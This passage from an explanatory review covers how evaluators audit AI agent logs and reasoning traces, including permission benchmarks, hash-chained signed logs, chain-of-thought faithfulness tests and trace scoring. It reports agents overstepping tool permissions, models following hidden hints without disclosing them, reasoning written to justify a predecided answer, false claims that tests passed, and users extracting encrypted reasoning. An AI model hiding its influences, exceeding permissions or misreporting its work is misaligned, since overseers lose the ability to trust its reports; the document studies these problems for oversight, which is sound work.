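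In another experiment, an agent built on GPT-6.1 Sol decided which of 2,009 compounds to test for a heart risk. Reading faulty predictions changed its decisions in 39 of 102 requests. Replacing the prediction file afterwards corrected none of the 39, because the agent's history still contained the old numbers. Restoring the agent's history and files to their state before it read the predictions, then supplying recomputed scores, corrected all 39.

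A log of the faulty runs could pass the second test, because the agent acted correctly on the numbers it received. Yi and colleagues caught the problem with a separate check of the arithmetic, which flagged all 16 sets of faulty predictions and did not flag the healthy set.

### HarnessAudit's independent evidence

The fourth test needs records that the agent can't write or edit. In May 2026, Liu, Guo and colleagues introduced HarnessAudit, which collects such records for agents and for the harness. The harness is the software that gives an agent its tools and passes messages between agents.

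The benchmark has 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and software engineering. A typical task involves four or five agents with different roles. The requests are harmless, such as processing a refund, but each task includes tools or records that some of the agents are not allowed to use. Most tasks run on databases that start with the same data every time, but the software tasks use real files.

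The system takes a snapshot of the environment before and after each run and logs tool calls, access to resources and messages between agents. The agents never see the audit rules, and scoring starts only after the run ends. A program then compares the log with the permissions and checks many of the goals against the final database or files. A language model judges anything the program cannot check.

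The overall score multiplies a boundary score, for staying within permissions, by a weighted average in which task completion counts for 70%. These are four of the ten setups:

| Model and harness | Task completion | Boundary score | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
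| Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.21 |

The setup with the best overall score completed less of its work than the other three. (The paper's text gives that score as 0.32, but its results table gives 0.41.) Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested. Teams of agents also broke more rules than single agents, scoring 0.64 for tool use compared with 0.91.

The boundary score penalizes unnecessary tool calls as well as dangerous ones. It subtracts 0.15 for each call to an unnecessary tool and 0.30 for each call to a forbidden one. Repeat calls count in full, so seven unnecessary calls of the same kind reduce that part of the score to zero. This helps explain why longer runs score worse.

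Liu and colleagues also conclude from low resource-access scores that agents tend to choose reasonable tools but use them on the wrong records. But those scores count calls to forbidden or unnecessary tools that handle records, while using a permitted tool on the wrong record affects a different score.

The evidence is also less independent than the design suggests, because for Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw the audit reads tool calls from the harness's own session files. If the harness failed to save a call, the call would also be missing from the audit log, although its effect might still appear in the final database. Each task ran only once, so normal variation between runs can't be measured.

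Snapshots taken before and after a run can miss changes the agent made and then undid. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) used a continuous record of file changes and found that both the agents' final reports and the final files could be misleading.

### Whether the answer came from the intended evidence

Even an accurate log may not show why an agent succeeded. In its log search, CAISI found agents that had come across existing solutions, but an agent can see an answer without using it. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) uses the term "success provenance" for whether a correct answer came from the information the benchmark meant to provide.

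The AcquaBench test runs each question under three conditions. In CLEAN, the agent has only the permitted sources. GOLD adds a source that contains the correct answer. SHAM adds the same source, but with the correct answer replaced by a wrong one of similar type and length. If the agent ignored the added source, its GOLD and SHAM scores would be about the same.

One question asks who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film. The agent got it wrong in CLEAN. In GOLD it read a source naming Alain Robbe-Grillet and answered correctly, and in SHAM it gave the substituted name. The main results come from 135 questions, each asked through four kinds of tool:

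| Model | CLEAN | GOLD | SHAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

GOLD scores are 19 to 26 percentage points higher than SHAM scores, so the agents often relied on the added source. This gap overstates how much a leaked answer would help, because wrong answers pull the SHAM scores below CLEAN. The gain from CLEAN to GOLD is 11 to 18 points.

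A leaked answer can also hide a difference between models. The larger Qwen model led the smaller one by 5.0 points in CLEAN but trailed by 0.6 points in GOLD, a difference too small to show that the order reversed.

Luo and Peng also tried to detect leaks from the logs alone. Their detector looked for a single source that shared many words with both the question and the agent's answer. It scored 0.93 to 0.97 in the main test, where 0.5 is chance. They then split the answer between two sources, so that one said a film was dedicated to a certain code and the other gave the name behind the code. Agents still used the information, with GOLD ahead of SHAM by 12 to 15 points, but the detector's score fell to 0.38 for one model and 0.14 for the other.

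The experiment used small, older models and questions from one benchmark, most with short answers. It measures reliance on a source across many runs, so it can't prove that a particular answer came from a leak.

### Hash chains and signatures

Someone could also edit a log after the run. A hash function, written H, turns any text into a short string that works like a fingerprint. Changing the text changes the hash, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find another text with the same one. In a hash chain, each event's hash also covers the previous hash:

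hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is event number i, ‖ means joining two pieces of text, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. With made-up hashes, the search for Alphabet's share price could give this chain:

```
e₁   search for the GOOGL price     h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ e₁)   = 7c1e
e₂   result: $185.35                h₂ = H(7c1e ‖ e₂) = b902
e₃   answer: $185.35                h₃ = H(b902 ‖ e₃) = 4fd8   (signed)
```

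If someone changes the result to $158.35, h₂ no longer matches, and correcting h₂ changes h₃. The editor could recalculate both hashes to make the chain consistent again, so the program that writes the log signs the last hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but the editor can't sign the new h₃ without the private key. Deleting the last event would also be detected, because the signature for h₃ doesn't match h₂.

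Cardillo (2026), in *RER Run Artifact Format*, proposes a file format based on this idea. Each event's hash covers its position, type, time, the previous event's hash and a separate hash of its content, so the owner can later remove private content without breaking the chain. A signed "envelope" in the file lists the models and tools the run may use and any limits on steps or spending.

A verifier makes seven checks:

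1. The file fits the schema.
2. The envelope matches its hash.
3. The envelope's signature is valid.
4. The events form an unbroken chain.
5. The last event's hash matches the one in the file's header.
6. The signature on the header is valid.
7. Any content still in the file matches its hash.

The verifier must run all seven checks even if one fails, so that the result shows what kind of change someone made. For example, altering an event's content without updating its hash fails only the seventh check, while deleting the last event fails the fifth and sixth.

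The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is an independent, informational submission, not an IETF standard. The June 2026 version expires on December 14, 2026.

A valid signature shows that nobody without the key has changed the record since the program signed it. Cardillo notes that whoever holds the key can still sign events that never happened or leave out real ones before signing. Step numbers may have gaps, so a missing number isn't evidence of a missing event. The seven checks don't compare the tools in the log with those the envelope allows, so a run that used a forbidden tool could pass. They also wouldn't catch the false claim that all 14 tests passed.

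To check whether the original record was accurate, Cardillo suggests using evidence from outside the file, such as proof of which software produced it or records from the other parties. For example, if an agent made a payment that its log left out, the bank's records would still show it.

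## Whether a trace shows how the answer was reached

Written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer. In the pencil problem, a model could remember the answer 26 and then write 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 10 = 26 to go with it. Both steps are correct, so the trace is valid even though the answer came first. This may be common. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a finding by Esakkiraja and colleagues (2026) that models decide on answers before generating their reasoning.

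For some purposes, the order doesn't matter. A proof that Lean's kernel accepts establishes its theorem whether the model found it by search, luck or copying. But a claim that a model can reason through new problems needs evidence that the steps produced the answer, because a model that only remembers answers will fail when the problems change.

Claims about motives also need such evidence. *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* gives the example of a model that assesses résumés. The applicant's gender and ethnicity affect its judgment, but neither appears in its reasoning. Every written step could be true, and a validity check would find nothing wrong.

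### Changing a step

Nwadike and colleagues describe a direct test. If a model depends on a step, changing that step should change the answer in a predictable way. An evaluator alters a number, removes a condition or replaces a tool result, and has the model continue from the edited trace. The evaluator then compares the new answer with the one the edit should produce. This is an intervention test, and its summary score is the intervention faithfulness rate:

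IFR = (1/N) Σⱼ (1/|Iⱼ|) Σᵢ fⱼ,ᵢ

Here N is the number of problems and Iⱼ is the set of changes for problem j. The value fⱼ,ᵢ is 1 if change i has the expected effect and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an evaluator tests the pencil problem and the earlier question about the value of 40 Alphabet shares, with these invented results:

| Problem | Change | Expected answer | Model's answer | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
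| Pencils | 3 × 12 = 36 becomes 38 | 28 | 28 | 1 |
| Pencils | 3 × 12 = 36 becomes 30 | 20 | 26 | 0 |
| Shares | Price of $185.35 becomes $158.35 | $6,334 | $6,334 | 1 |

The pencil problem scores 1/2 and the share problem scores 1/1, so the IFR is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. Each problem counts equally, however many changes the evaluator tries on it.

A 0 is hard to interpret. In the second row, the model may have ignored the trace, or it may have corrected the line because 3 × 12 isn't 30. Correcting the error is good behavior, but it lowers the score. The share price is a better target because the model can't work it out.

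A 1 shows only that the model used the 38 when the evaluator put it there. The model may not have needed that line in the original run, which the evaluator can check by also asking for the answer without any reasoning.

### Hints that the trace leaves out

Researchers have run such tests since at least 2023. That year, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut models' written reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, reworded it or replaced it with meaningless filler. If a model relies on the text, mistakes should change its answer and rewording should not. The results varied between models and tasks.

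In the same year, Turpin and colleagues instead changed the question by adding a cue that pointed to a particular answer, such as a set of example questions whose answer was always (A). Models followed the cue and wrote reasoning that justified the answer on other grounds. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes this as evidence that reasoning sometimes rationalizes an answer the model already had.

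In May 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. Their paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and code that appeared to be the grader and contained the answer. The models often switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports that they revealed it in 1–20% of cases.

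### Whether silence about a hint proves anything

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers have read too much into such results. A short text can't list everything that influenced an answer, so a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. They reran the hint test on three small models. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the traces didn't mention it, in line with earlier work. They then ran other tests on the same traces.

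In one test, researchers replaced the whole trace with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting, so the model had been relying on the text in those cases. In another test, researchers trained a copy of the model to forget a single step and checked whether its answer changed. For the smallest Llama model, at least half of the traces contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. This test covered only cases in which the model gave the same answer without a trace, so it shows that the model used the knowledge in the step but not that it needed to write the step down.

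The most informative experiment separated two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. The hint can act directly through the question, or indirectly by changing the reasoning, which then changes the answer. To separate them, the researchers combined questions and traces from different runs. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

```
Question      Trace written for      Chance of hinted answer
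plain         plain question         10%
with hint     plain question         30%     direct effect:    +20 points
plain         question with hint     45%     indirect effect:  +35 points
```

When the hint was framed as a Stanford professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models on all three question sets, even though the traces didn't mention the professor. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint was an answer key in the question's metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the answers.

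These results refute the idea that such reasoning never affects the answer. They don't help a reader learn about the hint, because the hint can influence the answer through the trace without being mentioned in it. In the résumé example, the applicant's gender might affect the answer entirely through the written steps, even if the steps never mention gender. Zaman and Srivastava accept that hint tests measure whether a model reports a known influence, but they object to treating that as the whole of faithfulness.

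Their other argument is weaker. They sampled many traces per question and calculated faithful@k, the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. With the professor hint, faithful@k reached almost 0.9 at k = 16 for one model. They take this as a sign of incompleteness, but the measure rises with k whenever a model mentions the hint some of the time. If each trace has a 10% chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. A checker usually has only one trace, and a high score across 16 traces doesn't make that trace more informative.

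The language model used to detect mentions of the hint in traces was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first two tests on traces that contained no words from the hint, and their findings held.

### Hint tests on newer models

In 2025, Anthropic wrote in several system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) that hint tests had stopped working because recent models rarely followed the hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports a rerun on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. An automated research system developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, ran the experiments.

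Every model still followed some hints. The newer Claude models followed them less often than the Claude models in the 2025 study, but much more often than the system cards implied. The GPT-5.6 models were among the most likely to follow an incorrect hint and rarely mentioned the hints they followed. Models with openly available weights were the most likely to mention the hints they followed.

All 30 models disclosed incorrect hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from the method. The researchers gave correct hints only on questions the model had first got wrong, and a model sometimes gets such a question right on a second try without using the hint. Excluding questions that the model ever solved unaided reduced the gap to 19 points. The remaining gap is a problem for validity checks. Models are least likely to disclose a hint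 when it leads to a correct answer, which they can often support with sound steps, so a trace can pass the check without disclosing the hint.

The results also depend on the judge. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 worked through a question on contract law, chose (B), and then noted that the metadata also gave (B). Claude 3 Opus classified the reasoning as dependent on the hint, while Claude Opus 4.8 classified the answer as reached independently. Across R1's traces, the measured rate of disclosure was much lower with the older judge than with the newer one, and close to the rate in the 2025 study. An apparent change in faithfulness between two studies could therefore come from a change of judge. R1 also followed incorrect hints far less often in the rerun than in the 2025 study, and the rerun did not establish why.

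Tests that alter the reasoning also give widely varying results. In a 2026 study by Young, cited in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open-weight models, and training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did. Another study cited there found that corrupting a step stopped affecting the answer between 70% and 85% of the way through the trace. An evaluator who alters only late steps could therefore wrongly conclude that the answer didn't depend on the reasoning.

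### Links in the text and links in the model

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether the links between steps in a trace's text match the influence of one step on another inside the model.

They first mapped the links a reader would see in the text. Language models divided 1,260 traces into steps and recorded how each step related to earlier ones, for example as a conclusion from them or an attempt to verify them. The researchers then measured influence inside the model with an existing method called Thought Anchors. It records the probabilities the model gives to each word fragment in a later step, hides one earlier step, and records them again. A large difference means the hidden step had a strong effect. In the pencil problem, they would hide "3 × 12 = 36" and see how much the probability of "36 − 10 = 26" fell.

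The main comparison used competition mathematics problems and QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The influence scores predicted the links in the text better than chance, but not significantly better than a rule that linked each step to the ones immediately before it.

The automatic links were imperfect, scoring 0.646 against human annotations on a scale where 1 means no missing or false links. This probably lowered the influence scores' results, but the same errors affected the nearest-step rule. A weak score also doesn't prove that the model never used a step, because when that step is hidden, a later line may repeat the 36 and the model can read it there.

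A checker can still use the words "from line 1" in a proof to decide what to test line 2 against, but they aren't good evidence that the model used line 1 when it wrote line 2. Showing that it did requires a separate test.

### Traces written by a second model

Lee and colleagues studied text that the solver itself had written. VeryTrace and Theoria instead translate the solver's prose into steps or states and check that translation, which is written by a second model or by the same model in a separate call. A pass therefore supports the reconstruction but doesn't show how the solver reached the answer.

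Suppose a solver remembers that x² = 3x has the solutions 0 and 3 and adds only a vague explanation. The translator could supply the missing derivation by factoring the equation, and the judges should pass it because it is sound. They would then know why the answer is right, but not whether the solver had factored the equation.

To run an intervention test, the evaluator would have to change the solver's own text and have the solver continue from there. Changing the factoring step in the reconstruction can't affect the answer, because the solver had already produced the answer and never received the reconstruction as input.

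Repairs widen the gap between the trace and how the solver reached its answer. In VeryTrace, the error report can influence the solver's next answer. In Theoria, a repair to the record may replace the solver's bad step with a sound one. Such repairs are useful for certifying answers, but they make the pass rate a poor measure of how well the solver reasons.

### What providers return

For many leading models, the solver's own text isn't available either. Developers usually reach these models through an API, an interface for sending requests from a program. This is what they could get back in late 2026:

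| Model | By default | On request | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Empty text field and an encrypted block | Summary | Never readable |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Count of reasoning tokens | Summary | Never readable |
| gpt-oss, run by the developer | Full text | – | Readable |

Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that a different model writes the summary and that the encrypted block holds the full reasoning. The developer sends the block back with the next request so Claude can continue from its earlier thinking. Some Claude models may also refuse to repeat their internal reasoning in the answer. OpenAI likewise provides encrypted reasoning for developers who don't store conversations on its servers. The Gemini models in the 30-model rerun also showed only summaries.

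The companies' main stated reason for showing summaries is to stop distillation, in which someone trains another model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* warns that a distilled copy can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written for the older o3 and o4-mini, gives only "safety" as the reason.

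Anthropic found that encrypting the reasoning did not fully protect it, because users could edit the conversation before an encrypted block and get Claude to decrypt and print the block's contents. With Fable 5.2, the API therefore returns an error if anything before the block has changed, unless the developer agrees to drop the block. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI removes the reasoning that follows an edit. Both measures also affect evaluators, who edit conversations for other reasons.

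Hidden reasoning also leaves gaps in saved logs. In *The text in Claude Code's extended thinking*, McCanna describes opening the session files of Anthropic's coding agent and finding a 600-character signature in place of the reasoning. If a log contains a summary instead, a checker that treats it as the original reasoning is grading text that another model wrote. This also limits the 30-model rerun, because the low disclosure rate for GPT-5.6 comes from summaries, and the summarizing model may have left out some mentions of hints.

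### What an outside checker can still test

With these closed models, an outsider can't compare the summary with the hidden reasoning or change a step in that reasoning. Anthropic's API ignores any text a developer writes into an empty reasoning field. Claude models since version 4.6 also reject requests in which the developer writes the beginning of the answer, so an evaluator can't use that method to make them continue from an edited trace.

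The evaluator can still change the question and ask it in a new conversation. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the input factors presented as decisive in a trace and checks whether the model's behavior changes accordingly. If a model explains that it rejected an applicant for lacking a degree, the evaluator can add a degree to the résumé and ask again, and could also try a version that changes only the applicant's name. If the explanation is accurate, only the added degree should change the decision. The test works even if the evaluator has only a summary or a short explanation in the answer.

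An evaluator can also replace a tool result before the model has read it, because the restrictions apply to reasoning that comes after an edit. The tool could return a share price of $158.35 instead of $185.35, as in the last row of the IFR example. If the model still answers $7,414, it probably didn't use the result. The evaluator also needs repeat runs with the original price as a baseline.

An evaluator can also ask for a proof or a structured solution in the visible answer and test those steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* used APIs to test whether the steps were necessary and sufficient for the answer in 16 leading models, including closed ones. But a reasoning model may write its visible steps after working out the answer in hidden text. If the visible steps then had little effect on the answer, that would show only that they weren't needed, and the hidden steps might still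 have been essential.

Open-weight models allow the full range of tests. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes a convention in which hosts return the model's raw reasoning unless the user opts out. An evaluator who runs the model can read every step, alter one and continue from there, or hide one and measure the effect on the next step. But results from gpt-oss can't replace a test of GPT-6.2, which was trained differently and has hidden reasoning.

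## Comparing traces from different systems

Even with a checker that can read traces from both systems, an evaluator has to combine the verdicts on individual steps into one score for each system. The choice of score can determine which system ranks higher.

### Two ways to add up the verdicts

Nwadike and colleagues define a step validity rate (SVR), which averages the share of steps that pass, and a verified solution rate (VSR), which is the share of problems in which every step passes:

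SVR = (1/N) Σⱼ (1/Tⱼ) Σₜ vⱼ,ₜ

VSR = (1/N) Σⱼ Πₜ vⱼ,ₜ

Here N is the number of problems and Tⱼ is the number of steps in the trace for problem j. The value vⱼ,ₜ is 1 if step t passes and 0 if it fails, so the product in the VSR is 1 only when all the steps pass.

SVR gives credit for partly correct traces, but it also depends on the size of the steps. Suppose a trace contains one error, and an evaluator cuts the same work into two, four or eight steps:

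| Steps | Steps that pass | SVR | VSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.875 | 0 |

The reasoning is the same in every row. A system that writes short steps can therefore get a higher SVR than one that makes the same mistake but writes longer steps. VSR avoids this problem because a single failed step makes it 0.

However, VSR penalizes long traces when the checker makes mistakes. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, independently, a sound trace of T steps passes with probability 0.98ᵀ. That is about 82% for 10 steps and 36% for 50. Two systems that never made an error could score 82% and 36% just because one wrote five times as many steps.

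The drop is smaller if the false rejections cluster in a few traces. But they may cluster because the checker handles one system's notation poorly, which would bias the comparison against that system. An evaluator can measure the problem by running the checker on sound traces of different lengths.

Nwadike and colleagues also suggest measuring the accuracy of answers at several fixed limits on steps or tokens, then averaging the results. Suppose system A gets 60% right with 1,000 tokens, 70% with 4,000 and 80% with 16,000, while system B gets 30%, 60% and 90%. A averages 70% and B averages 60%, although B is better at the highest limit. If the limits are set in tokens, the measure doesn't depend on how a trace is divided into steps. Under either kind of limit, it doesn't test whether the steps are sound.

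### Where one step ends

Some proof formats allow both coarse and fine steps, but the solver marks where each step ends when it writes the log. In prose, someone else usually has to decide where the steps end. In ReasoningFlow, Lee and colleagues normally treat a sentence as one step but split it if its parts serve different purposes. For example, they split "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" into a calculation and a plan.

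Lee and colleagues compared how a language model and a person split traces into steps. In 95.6% of the mismatches, one had split a sentence that the other had left whole, and the model was the one that split it in 64.2% of these cases. After looking at examples, they concluded that such differences have little effect on the overall structure of the argument. The differences would still change the SVR, which counts steps.

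Another choice is whether to count steps that make no claim. A plan can't be correct or incorrect in the way a calculation can, yet Lee and colleagues found that 24% to 51% of the "errors" flagged by leading trained scorers were plans or reflections. But if such steps automatically count as valid, a system can raise its SVR by adding remarks. For example, if one of two calculations is wrong, the SVR is 0.50, but adding two remarks such as "let me check this" would raise it to 0.75.

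The boundaries vary even more for agents. ATIF can treat a complete agent turn as one step. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, count each tool call and its result as one component, because together they make up a single interaction with the environment. Song, Ramaneti and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Data Protocol*, record the call and the result separately. Suppose an agent makes five tool calls in one turn, and one of the requests is wrong:

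| Unit | Number of units | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Agent turn (ATIF) | 1 | 0% |
| Call with its result (Chen and colleagues) | 5 | 80% |
| Call and result separately (Song and colleagues) | 10 | 90% |

A fair comparison of SVRs therefore requires cutting every system's traces by the same rule.

### Errors that the answer never uses

In a graph-structured trace, each step has links to the earlier steps that it builds on. A checker can start at the answer and follow these links backwards to find the steps that the answer uses. In this version of the pencil problem, the model makes a mistake and then corrects it:

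```
step 1    3 × 12 = 38      from the question     wrong
step 2    38 − 10 = 28     from step 1           follows from a wrong step
step 3    3 × 12 = 36      corrects step 1       right
step 4    36 − 10 = 26     from step 3           right
answer    26               from step 4
```

The answer uses only steps 3 and 4, so both SVR and VSR are 1 if the evaluator scores only those steps. Over the whole trace, VSR is 0, and SVR is 0.50 or 0.75 depending on whether step 2 counts as wrong.

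This works only if the format distinguishes kinds of link. Step 3 refers to step 1 to correct it, so a checker that followed every link would count the wrong multiplication as part of the argument. ReasoningFlow has 14 kinds of link, including inference, verification and contradiction. It also has eight kinds of step for text the model writes and one for text the user supplies.

Lee and colleagues explained in a 2025 preview that a reader should be able to understand and judge a step from the steps linked to it. A judge therefore doesn't have to read the whole trace. The links also help with cases like step 2, which benchmarks label differently. Lee and colleagues call a step a direct error if it is wrong although everything it builds on is right, and a propagated error if it follows correctly from a wrong step.

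A model sometimes makes a false statement deliberately, as in a proof by contradiction, where it assumes something false to refute it. Lee and colleagues found 161 patterns of this kind and 2,514 in which a model worked through one assumption after another. A checker should judge whether the later steps follow from the assumption rather than whether they are true.

In June 2026, Lee and colleagues reported that most errors in long reasoning traces don't contribute to the final answer. For three reasoning models, 79.6% of the wrong steps led to no answer, 6.0% led to a correct answer and 14.4% led to a wrong one. These figures are averages over six combinations of model and question set. Counting every error equally gives about 83%, 6% and 11%.

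The share of unused errors varied between models. The questions came from a high-school mathematics competition and a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science:

| Model | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 79.7% | 82.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.3% | 86.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.9% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (not a reasoning model) | 33.7% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | 90.0% | 28.9% |

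The finding is consistent for the three reasoning models but not for the other two. All five are older models with open weights.

Lee and colleagues also checked 30 of the apparently unused errors by hand. In three cases, the annotation lacked a link, so the answer may have depended on the error. The other 27 were unused, usually because the model had switched to another approach or corrected itself.

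When GPT-5.1 replaced Gemini as the annotator of DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces, the share of unused errors hardly changed (89.7%). But the share of errors that led to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%, and the share that led to a correct answer rose from 3.7% to 9.2%. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that most errors are unused than it does about the effects of the rest.

The error labels were also imperfect. The researchers reviewed 153 steps that the judge had marked as wrong and found that 61.4% were clear errors, 19.0% were partly wrong and 19.6% were not errors.

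### What scoring only the used steps hides

Scoring only the used steps tests whether the final argument is correct. That is usually enough for a proof, but it does not distinguish a system that made fifty mistakes and discarded them from one that made none. The first system probably took longer and cost more, and its trace is harder to read.

An agent's discarded actions may also have lasting effects. If an agent deletes the wrong folder and then completes the task another way, the files are still gone even if its answer doesn't depend on the deletion.

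Sometimes the discarded work is part of the argument. When a model chooses (D) by ruling out (A), (B) and (C), its answer depends on all three rejections. If the graph links the answer only to the evidence for (D), an error in ruling out (C) won't affect the score.

A missing link can also hide an error, so a system that writes its own links could improve its score by leaving some out. A checker can prevent this by testing whether each step follows from only the steps it cites. If a necessary premise is missing, the step fails, much as an LRAT proof fails when a necessary hint is missing. Publishing scores for both the whole trace and the used steps would show how much faulty work each system discarded.

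### Converting agent runs into one schema

A checker must first be able to read the traces. Song and colleagues designed the Agent Data Protocol (ADP) to combine training data from different agents. It represents a run as an alternating sequence of actions and observations, with an ID and a field for extra details.

ADP has three kinds of action. An API action contains a function name and its arguments, a code action contains a program and its language, and a message action contains text for the user. API and code actions can also include a written reason for the action. A text observation contains text from the user or the environment, while a web observation can contain a page's address, its contents and a screenshot. For example, a request to open a page is an API action, and the page that loads is a web observation.

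A shared schema reduces the number of converters. With D datasets and A agents, direct conversion takes D × A programs, but conversion through ADP takes D + A. Song and colleagues used 4,892 lines of code to convert 13 datasets into ADP and an average of 77 lines to convert ADP for each agent. For 100 agents, they estimate 12,592 lines through ADP and 489,200 for direct conversion. This assumes a direct converter would be about as long as a converter into ADP.

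The 13 datasets contain about 1.3 million trajectories, but about 83% of them come from one dataset, Orca AgentInstruct, where trajectories average only 1.3 rounds. The paper gives an overall average of 10.1 rounds, but this counts each dataset equally. Weighted by size, the average is about 1.8, because most of the trajectories are short. Song and colleagues sampled from the larger datasets so that these would not dominate training.

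They then trained small models on the converted data. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-Coder on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to fix real software bugs:

| Model size and agent | No extra training | One dataset | ADP mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, SWE-agent | 0.4% | 15.2% | 20.2% |
| 32 billion, SWE-agent | 2.2% | 40.2% | 40.3% |
| 32 billion, OpenHands | 10.6% | 20.6% | 36.8% |

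The mixture helped in all three cases, although in one it did no better than a single dataset, so the converted runs kept enough information for a model to learn from them. It is unclear how much the format itself contributed, because a direct conversion of the same data might have worked just as well.

The actions and observations have no standard field for a call ID, so a checker has to match results to requests by their order. Written reasons accompany all the tool calls in some datasets, 42% in SWE-Gym and none in Mind2Web. An evaluator therefore couldn't compare the reasoning in Mind2Web with that in another dataset, even though both use the same schema.

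### Comparing how coding agents work

He, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ProcCtrlBench*, convert logs in order to evaluate how coding agents work. Fixed rules turn each raw log into a sequence of events with seven parts. An event in which an agent runs some tests could look like this:

```
type          tool call
text          "I'll run the tests."
tool call     run("pytest")
result        14 passed
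operation     test program started
context       12,000 tokens in use
dependency    parent step 2, main agent
```

The last part can also identify a branch or a unit of the workflow. It records where the event belongs in the run, but not which earlier facts the agent used.

The benchmark covers 11 kinds of defect in these events. For example, a "dead step" produces a result that nothing later uses, and a "duplicate step" repeats a call although nothing relevant has changed, so rerunning the tests after an edit doesn't count. "Ghost context" is outdated text that still takes up space in the model's context.

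Two people labelled each of 200 cases, and a third settled disagreements. The detectors scored 0.85 for duplicate steps and ghost context, where 1 would mean no missed defects and no false alarms. They scored only 0.53 for "weak tool", a suitable tool that the model has trouble finding or using. The labellers also agreed least about that defect. All these scores may be somewhat too high because the researchers had used 80 of the 200 cases to tune the detectors.

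He and colleagues compared 11 combinations of agent and model. Their overall score combines the defects with a measure of how easily a person could understand, interrupt, correct or undo the agent's work. They also report a rate of "fragile success", for runs that reach a correct result through a poor process. Here are five of the combinations:

| Agent and model | Outcome score | Process score | Fragile success |
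|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 0.768 | 0.742 | 10.8% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 | 0.759 | 0.731 | 11.7% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 0.745 | 0.703 | 14.6% |
| Qoder, Ultimate mode | 0.744 | 0.714 | 13.6% |
| OpenCode, Qwen3 Coder Plus | 0.712 | 0.648 | 20.2% |

The 11 combinations rank almost the same on process scores as on outcome scores, except that Qoder and OpenCode with GPT-5.4 swap places. (The paper reports a fall of two places for OpenCode because it ranks that combination joint fourth on outcomes, although the other fourth-placed system scored higher.) The overall process score therefore adds little to a leaderboard. He et al. see the detailed findings as the main product because these can show a developer what to fix.

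GPT-5.4 had a better process score in Codex CLI than in OpenCode, so the scores measure the combination of agent and model, not the model alone. Small differences in score may also be due to chance. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the cases, the top combination came first only 63% of the time.

### What conversion leaves out

When one agent takes over another's conversation from an ATIF file, Harbor converts the file into the new agent's format and keeps the supported messages, tool calls and tool results. The conversion may omit system messages, images and other non-text content, and details specific to the original agent. Loading an agent's original session file loses nothing, but only the same agent can read it.

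A missing system message can change a verdict. Suppose the first agent's instructions prohibited edits to test files, and the agent edited one. A checker that read only the converted conversation would have no reason to reject the edit.

The ATIF converter in Transluce's tool Docent instead stops with an error if a file contains images, refers to a subagent, continues an earlier trajectory or has a malformed sequence of steps. This prevents a checker from treating an incomplete record as complete. But dropping the rejected files may bias the comparison, because long runs and runs with subagents are more likely to be missing. Evaluators should therefore report the number of rejected files for each system beside its score.

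Another reason to remove material is to save space. Letta's *Trajectory* (2026) gives token counts for some real coding sessions in four forms:

| Form | Claude Code sessions | Codex sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Original log | 951,115 | 3,919,385 |
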